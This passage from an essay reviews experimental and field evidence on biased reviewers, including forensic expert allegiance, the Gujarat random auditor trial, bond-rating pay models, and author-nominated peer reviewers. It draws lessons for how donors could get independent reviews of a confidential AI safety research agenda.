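The experiment tests for allegiance without a long relationship. The experts owed the lawyer nothing and had no career at his agency to protect. Murrie and colleagues argue that allegiance is stronger in real cases, because experts may deal with a lawyer for months and can choose which further evidence to collect. But experts in real cases also face cross-examination and risk their reputations. A confidential reviewer often has the long relationship and never faces cross-examination, so the experiment is more likely to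 understate the problem for her than to overstate it.

### Who takes the job

Random assignment also prevented the selection that can occur in a real trial, where a lawyer can look for an expert who already agrees with him. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes this expert, an outlier whose views happen to suit the client, from the "hired gun" and from the expert who unconsciously tries to be a good team member.

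Experts also select themselves, by choosing which cases to take. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was in force. In capital cases, 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, 20% would work for none of them, and 9% would refuse only the prosecution. Nobody would refuse only the defence. On a scale from 1 to 9, support for the death penalty averaged 3.3 among those who would work for anyone, 2.7 among those who refused every case, and 2.0 among those who refused only the prosecution.

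These are stated intentions, and only about a third of the psychologists Neal contacted returned the survey. But the same filter could affect a director who invites friends and sceptics in equal numbers. A researcher who thinks safety work should be public may refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the group that accepts will then be friendlier than the group the director invited.

### Mixed replications

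Later experiments found weaker effects, and sometimes none. McAuliff and Arter (2016) gave 100 experts on witness suggestibility a police interview with a five-year-old. Half saw a version full of leading questions, and half saw a sounder one. Experts planned to emphasise points that suited the side that had hired them only when they saw the sounder interview. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, has this backwards in its title. The hiring side did not significantly change how experts rated the interview or the child's accuracy in either version.

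If this carries over to research agendas, capture matters least for plainly terrible agendas and most for those that are middling or hard to judge, which donors probably see much more often.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, included the neutral employer that Murrie's experiment lacked. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous allegation of child abuse to assess for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer, or for the court. Credibility ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged about 20 among those working for the defence, 27 among those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 among those working for the court. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Participants also listed the evidence they found most compelling. On a scale from −1 to +1, the choices of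 those working for the defence leaned 0.19 further towards the defence than those of participants working for the alleged victim's lawyer, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.047).

In both studies, the employer had a clearer effect on which evidence the experts stressed than on their ratings. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, a survey of evaluators, similarly reports that those working for the defence preferred ways of presenting a risk score that conveyed low risk and high uncertainty, while those working for the prosecution preferred ways that conveyed high risk. So a reviewer's severity rating might be roughly right even when the review never mentions the 31 misses. Someone checking a review should look in the appendix for what the review left out, as well as ask whether the rating seems fair.

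Otzipka and Volbert also tested a way to reduce the bias. About half of their participants used a method from intelligence analysis, in which the analyst lists the evidence, marks whether each item fits each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence against it because there was so little bias to remove. Otzipka and Volbert review a stronger negative result from Sauerland and colleagues, who did produce allegiance, using letters from the defence or the prosecution. Neither an instruction to consider both sides nor a set of alternative scenarios reduced it. Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters but could not produce the bias. Allegiance after such brief contact seems to be real but unreliable, and no checklist has been shown to remove it.

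### Paying for accuracy

A reviewer who has written a mild review may believe it, or she may have softened it deliberately. One test is to ask her again in private and pay her for being right. She should now give her real opinion if she softened the review deliberately, but she will repeat the mistake if she has persuaded herself that the review is correct.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 112 people, mostly in their twenties, negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information. The agents first advised their clients openly, then privately gave the experimenters their own estimates of the company's value. An agent earned $3 more if the private estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel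 of accounting and finance professors had chosen.

The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these effects account for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

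Three dollars is a small incentive to abandon a position, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told their clients. Reviewers who have publicly praised an agenda are in a similar position, so the experiment fits a group's long-standing supporters better than reviewers who are new to its agenda.

The experiment also compared ways of paying the agents. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small fee plus future business worth up to $10, at the client's discretion. The private estimates were about equally biased under all three. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, too few to detect anything but a very large difference, so the form of pay may still affect bias.

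The prospect of future business did change the open advice. About half of the agents on the other two schemes endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. Two-thirds of this last group's revisions told the client to be more extreme, which meant a higher price for a seller or a lower one for a buyer, and only 27% advised moderation. A reviewer who wants another invitation could likewise write ten pages of criticism that only urges the director to do more of what she already wants. The number of objections in a review is therefore a poor sign of independence, and donors should ask whether acting on any of them would require the group to give something up.

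In a second experiment with the same company and 112 new participants, Moore and colleagues varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paper, and some chatted with them for a few minutes. The agents' private estimates again differed by side, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and closeness made no significant difference. The average bias was smaller among agents who never met their client, at $1.4 million instead of $3.5 million, but this could be chance (p = 0.11). The experiment also did not test the effect of a long relationship, such as years of sharing an office.

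The study's remaining experiment is closest to the donors' choice. It gave 139 auditors at a large US firm five accounting problems with no clear answer. Half of them read a line saying that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The groups differed even though no real client would see their answers and the auditors had good reason to guard against bias. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

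### Unintended bias and deliberate softening

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the gradual build-up of pressure to slant a conclusion "moral seduction". In their account, most professionals don't notice this pressure. They feel that each decision was justified and that outsiders who worry about conflicts of interest are ignorant or unfair.

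The experiments support the claim that people don't notice their own bias. When Murrie's team surveyed its experts afterwards, all of them agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought themselves fairly free of it. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. The experiments offer no evidence that the pressure builds gradually, because each session lasted a day at most and nobody followed the experts for years. They also don't show that all the bias was unintentional. The lawyer in Murrie's experiment hinted at future work, so some experts may have shaded their scores on purpose.

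The right remedy depends on whether a reviewer knows she is softening her verdict. A higher chance of exposure can deter a reviewer who knows, but not one who sincerely believes her mild verdict, because she thinks she has nothing to hide. She can also honestly sign a declaration of independence, so donors learn little from it.

A back-check, in which a second reviewer independently checks a sample of the findings, helps whether the first reviewer softens them deliberately or through unintended bias. It deters deliberate softening, but it can only correct unintended bias after the fact, and only if the second reviewer doesn't share that bias. Moore and colleagues conclude from their 2010 experiments that ending partisan allegiances may be the only way to end conflicts of interest. Short role-plays can't establish that much, but the conclusion is a good reason to change who hires the reviewer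 before putting much effort into warnings and training.

### When investors choose the auditor

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, found that auditors in experimental markets violated their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them. They could measure violations directly, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory because nobody can be sure what an auditor really concluded.

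*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* is a survey experiment with 81 Chinese auditors that tested appointment by a regulator instead of by investors. They too were more independent when the company's management did not appoint them. A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat later tested a related reform on working environmental auditors.

The director's donors could in principle hire her reviewers themselves, but the benefit depends on what the donors want. An investor about to buy shares wants to know if the accounts are wrong. A donor who has already paid for two years of the agenda and told others it is promising may hope for good news almost as much as the director does.

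### Disclosing a conflict

A simpler remedy is to leave the reviewer in place and tell readers about the tie. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every conflict-of-interest policy includes such disclosure. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

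Disclosure can leave readers worse off, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer would overrate the director's agenda by two points out of ten if her tie were undisclosed, but by four if she disclosed it. Donors who read the disclosure take off one point, so their estimate is three points too high instead of two.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who has warned the reader may feel morally free to push harder, and she may also do so because she expects the reader to discount her advice. Their *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examined both reasons and found one remedy for the readers' side of the problem, which is to show them biased advice next to unbiased advice. For the director's donors, this would mean reading the old office-mate's review alongside a stranger's, and not just a footnote about the shared office.

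Other experiments found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers know how to treat a liar's advice, but not how to adjust for a sincere expert whose judgement may have shifted by some unknown amount. Cain is defending his own earlier result, and critics of that result reply that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm outside the laboratory. Confidential review has little feedback and few sanctions, since donors seldom learn how good an agenda was and a non-disclosure agreement hides most of what they could punish.

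Donors cannot correct for a tie they don't know about, so keeping it secret is still no solution. The perverse effect of disclosure depends on the reviewer feeling that she has given fair warning. If the director had to disclose how many reviewers she asked, no reviewer would feel freer to exaggerate, and the donors could correct for reviewer shopping.

### Critics told to disagree

A group can add a hostile bias, rather than remove a friendly one, by appointing someone to attack the plan. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, has tested whether such a devil's advocate works as well as a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with others whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that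 the compensation should be low. In some groups, a third person argued for a high amount, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, but participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that groups produced. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate. The group knew that the first believed what he was arguing, knew that the second didn't, and did not know what the third believed. Groups did better with a sincere dissenter than with any of the three. So an assigned role seems to weaken even a sincere critic, and a director who finds a real sceptic might do better not to introduce her as the official critic. Nemeth's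 explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't properly argue with somebody who is pretending.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on structured disagreement was more favorable to appointed critics. It found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after getting an expert's recommendation with no criticism. This doesn't contradict Nemeth, who compared appointed dissent with sincere dissent rather than with none. If both are right, a closed group should look for a sincere critic first and appoint a devil's advocate if it can't find one, which may happen often in such a small field.

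Appointed critics may be particularly useful for finding weak premises. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which the group debates a plan against a rival built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions. A research agenda whose second and third years depend on one untested assumption about a detector could benefit from a devil's advocate.

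Most of this research measures how well a group thinks after hearing a critic. It provides less evidence about whether a critic would find a flaw, which requires close reading, or report it to donors at the risk of losing access. None of the critics in these experiments had a career that depended on the people they were criticising.

The work on hired experts suggests that a critic whom the donors hire to build the case against an agenda might come to believe that case, and so become more like a sincere dissenter, though these experiments did not test this. Moore's agents came to believe, at least in part, the valuations that suited their clients. The hired critic might also sincerely overstate the case, a charge that critics later made against Team B, the outside panel that challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength in 1976.

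## Field trials and rule changes in who picks and pays the reviewer

Laboratory experiments on hired experts last a day at most, and the experts have no real client to lose. A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat involved environmental auditors with real clients. In 2009, the state's pollution regulator and a team of economists changed who picked and paid the auditors at about half the factories in the trial. Two rule changes in US finance provide weaker evidence because they were not randomly assigned.

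### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1995, farmers took the Gujarat government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts that the High Court responded by requiring polluting factories to get audits from outside firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons of the year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

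The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all described the audits as unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800, but plants paid about $480 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could be had for $200. At those prices, some auditors presumably skipped readings.

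The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
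- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by returning unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same spots. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing for these clients.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who did best against the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the worst quarter $700.

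### Readings just below the limit

To find out how auditors behaved under the old rules, the researchers needed a second measurement at plants where the auditors did not expect one. Near the end of the second year, they had the same colleges take this measurement at a sample of those plants.

The results were especially clear for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of the plants, and above the limit at 7%. The back-checks found 19% of the plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

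The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks didn't. A cluster could form without fraud if plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet, but then the back-checks would have clustered there too. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure properly, so some of the cleanest plants got no credit for being clean.

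Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported 85% of readings as within the limit, but back-checks found that only 56% were. The difference of 29 percentage points is the estimated rate of false passes.

### Effects on reports and on pollution

Under the new rules, the rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors had also been understating pollution levels by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new rules cut this by about 70%. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors still put 39% of plants in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

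About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

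The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. These plants improved because only they had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

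The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that the old system was too weak a comparison, since auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit were bound to do badly, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. This is a fair reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere. Many of the Gujarat auditors also seem to have been inventing numbers, which is a cruder fault than an old office-mate's sincere leniency. But the director's donors also rely on reviewers chosen and paid by the person under review.

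### Which part of the bundle worked

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Back-checks alone would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win clients. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

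Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. So the trial's result was not just due to attracting more honest firms, or to making auditors richer and therefore more honest, since a richer firm would have been more honest at all its plants. A stricter comparison, which matches each reading to its back-check, gave a similar result for these firms but was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

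The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, so its effect can be roughly isolated. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling gradually, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the number of audit firms working under the new rules also rose from 18 to 27 that year, and the new firms may have reported differently. Auditors under the new rules had already reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, when there was no bonus and no specified penalty for inaccuracy.

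The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker, and Duflo and colleagues call it tentative. When the colleges visited plants under the old rules, the auditors of those plants apparently realised that somebody might check them there too, and their later reports became more accurate. Auditors under the new rules, who had expected checks for nearly two years, showed no such change.

### What Gujarat did next

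The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent, which took until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence who audits whom. The plants still pay for the audits, at a fixed price.

J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes the tested reforms as part of the regulator's strategy. But 3ie, which helped fund the trial, found that the regulator was still not doing on-site back-checks in 2019, and that officials were reading the audit reports instead. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie thinks a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle.

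By the researchers' reasoning, leaving this part out is risky. A plant can no longer look for a lenient auditor, but it can still offer a bribe to the one it gets, and an official who reads a false report at a desk may not notice that it is false. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports whether the audits remained accurate after 2015. Duflo and colleagues had warned that two years was a short test and that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

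Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on similar schemes but changed nothing. Then India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still provides for audits that a project's own backers assign, which may turn out to be a loophole. The National Productivity Council, a government body, took charge of the scheme in March 2026, and in June its website still described the application forms for auditors as coming soon.

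### Standard & Poor's begins charging issuers

The credit rating agency Standard & Poor's earned its money from investors until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970, so it could serve as a comparison because its source of income did not change in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, while Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Before the switch, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterwards, Standard & Poor's raised its ratings and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this, because Moody's was rating the same ones.

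The rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category on average. It occurred only in bonds where the agency had more reason to please the issuer, either because the expected fee was higher or because the bond was weaker and its issuer had more to gain from a better rating. Dependence on the client explains this pattern better than a general change of standards does. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

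Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, their ratings predicted defaults more accurately and sooner, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. It attributes the higher ratings to better information. Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh when it had less money for research, or issuers may have told more to an agency they were paying.

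Both studies could be right. An agency that learns more about its clients can get better at telling strong bonds from weak ones while also rating its best-paying clients slightly too high. Similarly, a director might show her paid reviewers files she would never show a stranger, and get a review that is better informed but still too kind.

Because there is only one switch to study, anything else that changed at Standard & Poor's in mid-1974 could also have affected the result. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that letting issuers shop around inflates ratings, but argues that removing this incentive wouldn't be enough to make ratings more accurate. The Gujarat trial doesn't settle that dispute, because it added checks and a bonus for accuracy at the same time as it stopped plants from paying their auditors.

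### Loan officers and appraisers

Before a US bank lends money on a house, an appraiser estimates what the house is worth. An appraisal below the agreed price can block the loan. Until 2009, loan officers, who often earn a commission only if the loan goes through, could choose the appraiser.

An investigation by New York's attorney general led to the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which stopped loan officers from doing this. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many US mortgages, agreed to the code, which took effect in May 2009. According to Bloomberg View's *Guess What's Holding Back Housing* (2015), the Dodd-Frank Act replaced it a year later but kept its rules. Lenders still ordered and paid for appraisals, but through people separate from those who sold the loans. In the director's group, the equivalent would be for a board committee to choose the reviewers.

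*The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that the code made inflated appraisals less likely, although appraisals remained inflated on average. It used records of both approved and rejected mortgage applications. This matters because records of completed loans leave out many of the sales that a low appraisal stopped, just as a list of funded research agendas leaves out those that a harsh review kept from being funded.

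The code also made appraisals below the agreed price significantly more common and mortgages harder for buyers to get. Some of these appraisals were probably too low. But any reform that removes a favourable bias will produce more low verdicts, even if reviewers become no more pessimistic than the facts justify. Suppose every house sells for exactly what it is worth, and appraisers' honest errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. If they also add 5% to please the loan officer, 16% of appraisals will be below the price. Halving that bias raises the share to 31%, and removing it raises the share to 50%.

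*The Pattern of Appraisal Bias in the Third District* (Ding, 2014) found that 9.2% of appraisals, far less than 50%, were below the agreed price between 2007 and 2011 in the Philadelphia Fed's district (Delaware and parts of Pennsylvania and New Jersey). Appraisers usually know the agreed price, and many may simply confirm it, which would keep the share low. Changing who picks the appraiser might therefore leave some bias. Likewise, a reviewer picked by the board would still know from the director's eighty pages what she hopes to hear.

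The share of low appraisals in Ding's data peaked in the period that began in mid-2009, just after the code took effect. The housing crisis was also affecting appraisals then, so the timing alone does not show how much of the peak the code caused.

### What carries over to a research agenda

Making reviewers independent of the group they review carries over better to AI safety research than checking their accuracy, because research judgments are harder to verify than chimney measurements. If two technicians measure the same chimney ten days apart and get very different numbers, one of them has probably made a mistake or the plant has changed. But two reviewers who disagree about a research agenda may both be competent and honest, and it may take years to find out who was right.

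Random assignment needs no true value, but it does need a pool of qualified people. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, and any of them could take the same standard readings. Suppose the director's field has only ten suitable reviewers, six of them her friends. If she chose, she might pick three friends, whereas a random draw of three would include at least one of the other four reviewers 83% of the time. But if nine of the ten accepted the agenda's main premise, a random draw of three would include the one dissenter only 30% of the time. Random assignment prevents the director from choosing the friendliest reviewers, but it can't add a point of view that the pool lacks.

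A group with secrets to protect will also want the right to refuse a reviewer, and it may have good reasons, such as that the reviewer works for a competitor. But each refusal gives the group back some of the power that the lottery took away. If the director can strike two strangers from the list of ten, the chance of drawing at least one stranger falls from 83% to 64%. If she can strike four, it falls to zero.

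A flat fee from a common pool can also be used for AI safety reviews, provided that it covers the cost of the work. Gujarat's plants paid less than an honest audit cost, and a few thousand dollars may also be too little for someone to check every appendix of an eighty-page document and rerun the important tests. But a common pool doesn't address access dependence, which was not a problem in Gujarat because auditors had little to gain from a plant besides fees.

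In AI safety research, back-checks can be used only for claims that someone can check again, such as the detector's 31 misses. The second reader doesn't need to be an expert on deceptive AI, so she could come from a neighbouring field and have no stake in the group's models, much as the engineering colleges had no stake in the auditors' clients. The drawback is that one more person has to see the confidential material.

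The board would also have to check reviews more often than the checks' success rate in Gujarat might suggest. In the earlier example, the reviewer stayed honest if her chance of exposure was above 15%. If a check caught softening only half the time, the board would have to check more than 30% of reviews to keep her above that threshold.

Gujarat's bonus for accuracy is the part of the reform that transfers least well to AI safety research. When a second reviewer judges a claim such as "this theory of deception is wrong", the result shows whether the two reviewers agree, not whether they are right. A bonus for matching would reward each reviewer for guessing what the other will write, much as Prendergast's yes-men guess what their boss thinks.

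One way to partly check reviewers' accuracy is to give them a case where the right answer is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports the change. The board could plant a known error, such as a misreported test result, in some copies of the agenda and pay reviewers who point it out. This would test whether a reviewer reads closely and reports what she finds, but not whether she can see that the whole plan rests on a bad premise. Some reviewers might also spend their time hunting for planted errors.

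Severity ratings might cluster the way the readings did just below the limit. If donors stop funding an agenda when a reviewer calls a problem critical, captured reviewers have a reason to call it moderate. A funder with records of many reviews could look for an excess of moderate ratings, but it would need independent ratings of the same problems to tell whether the reviewers were lenient or the field really has many moderate problems. One group's three reviews are too few to show any pattern.

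Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could shut a plant down. A harsh review changes a research agenda only if the board or the donors are willing to act on it. The plants were also legally required to submit an audit, yet about 30% of those in the trial filed none in a given year, under both the old and new rules. No law requires a closed group to ask for a review. A director who expected a strict reviewer she didn't know, and who had nothing to lose by declining, could go without a review, so an independent system would work only if donors made funding conditional on taking part.

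## Peer reviewers nominated by authors and grant applicants

Many journals and research funders let scientists suggest who should review their work. These reviewers resemble the director's three reviewers more closely than auditors or court experts do, because they judge research, mostly for no pay, and the person under review suggested them. The main difference is that the editor or funder decides which suggestions to use and usually adds other reviewers. Researchers can therefore compare suggested reviewers with the others, often on the same piece of work.

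### One assessor in two roles

The Australian Research Council, a public funder, used to let applicants nominate assessors for their own proposals. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2003), in *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals*, analysed about 10,000 ratings and found that nominated assessors gave higher ratings than assessors chosen by the council's panels. Among 2,330 proposals with at least one assessor of each kind, the nominated assessors' ratings were substantially higher in all nine groups of disciplines. Their ratings also matched other assessors' ratings and the council's final assessment less closely.

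Some people assessed one proposal as the applicant's nominee and another as the panel's choice. They overrated the proposals for which applicants had nominated them, but not the others, so applicants were not just finding lenient people. If one of the director's reviewers was tough on somebody else's agenda, that should reassure donors only a little.

*Improving the peer review process for grant applications*, a summary of the research on the council, calls this the only major systematic bias found. The research also tested for many others, including bias related to applicants' age, gender and university. The council stopped using nominated assessors.

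Besides the bias, assessors in general agreed very little. Jayasinghe and colleagues put the reliability of a single rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in the sciences. *Peer review in the funding of research in higher education* reports 0.53 for ratings averaged over 4.3 assessors, which is about what the standard formula for averaging predicts. By the same formula, three assessors would reach only 0.43, and it would take 16 to reach 0.8, which may be more suitable reviewers than the director's field has. Replacing her three friends with three strangers would remove a bias, but the donors would still get an unreliable verdict.

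Science assessors who rated fewer proposals also gave higher ratings, apparently because they had less to compare them with. Someone who reads only one secret agenda in her career has even less to compare it with. *Peer review in the assessment and funding of research* (Jayasinghe, 2003) recommends that the council get more reviews per proposal and give most of the work in each subfield to a small, carefully selected core of reviewers.

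### Larger studies in Switzerland and Britain

The Swiss National Science Foundation accepted applicants' suggestions for reviewers until 2016. In *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (2020), Severin, Martins and colleagues, who were affiliated with the foundation, analysed 38,250 of its reviewers' reports. On a scale from 1 to 6, reviewers nominated by applicants gave an average score of 5.12, and those chosen by the foundation gave 4.43. Adjusting for differences between proposals, applicants and reviewers reduced the gap from 0.69 points to 0.49, which is about 0.4 standard deviations and six times the gap between male and female applicants with the same adjustments.

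The foundation's staff had already screened the nominees for conflicts of interest by checking whether they worked at the applicant's institution, had published with the applicant in the past five years, or had applied for money in the same round. These checks would catch a current colleague, but they could easily miss the director's former office-mate and would certainly miss a stranger who agrees with her about almost everything.

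The reviewers the foundation chose may not have been neutral either. Reviewers based in Switzerland scored proposals 0.47 points lower than reviewers abroad, and one explanation Severin and colleagues offer is that some were marking down their competitors. The gap between nominated and other reviewers therefore doesn't measure how far either group's scores were from the proposals' true quality.

The gap was much larger in Britain. *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) studied 15,047 reviews for the Economic and Social Research Council, the UK's largest funder of social science. Nominated reviewers gave the top grade, "outstanding", 59% of the time, while independent reviewers gave it 17% of the time. 4% of nominated reviewers graded a proposal "satisfactory" or lower, compared with 27% of independent ones. If reviewers' grades were unrelated, three nominated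 reviewers would all call a proposal outstanding about one time in five, and three independent reviewers about one time in 200. Reviewers do agree slightly, so unanimity is somewhat more common in both cases.

A donor might hope to correct for this by marking every nominated review down. But the correlation between two independent reviewers' grades was about 0.2, and between a nominated and an independent reviewer's it was only 0.07. Suppose that the only thing reviewers' grades have in common is the quality of the proposal. Then an independent reviewer's grade accounts for about 20% of the variation in quality, and a nominated reviewer's for about 2.5%. Marking down the nominated grade would remove the inflation, but what remained would say very little about the proposal. (This calculation is unfair to nominated reviewers if they see real merits that the others all miss.)

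### Similar comments, kinder verdicts

Journal reviewers suggested by authors may write comments of similar quality to those from reviewers chosen by editors, but recommend acceptance more often. *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager, Parkin and Tamber, 2006) examined 100 papers submitted to medical journals, each reviewed by one person the authors had suggested and one the editor had found. Two raters who did not know which was which scored the reports on seven questions, such as whether the reviewer identified the strengths and weaknesses of the method and supported comments with examples from the paper. On a scale from 1 to 5, suggested reviewers' reports averaged 2.24 and the others 2.34, a difference that could be due to chance. But 47 of the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and 10 recommended rejection, compared with 35 and 23 of the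 editors' reviewers.

Schroter, Tite and colleagues (2006), in *Differences in review quality and recommendations for publication*, found the same pattern in 788 reviews of 329 papers at ten journals. Quality scores were almost equal, at 2.58 and 2.64. In the journals that asked for a recommendation, 57% of suggested reviewers favoured acceptance and 13% favoured rejection, compared with 46% and 24% of reviewers chosen by editors. Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, examined 800 reports from three more journals and also found similar quality but more favourable recommendations from suggested reviewers. At two of the journals, only 2% to 5% of suggested reviewers recommended rejection.

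Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that the questions behind the equal quality scores measure how detailed and thorough a report is, not whether its criticisms are valid or whether the reviewer noticed the paper's flaws. A ten-page review of the director's agenda could score well on all seven questions without mentioning the 31 models that the detector missed.

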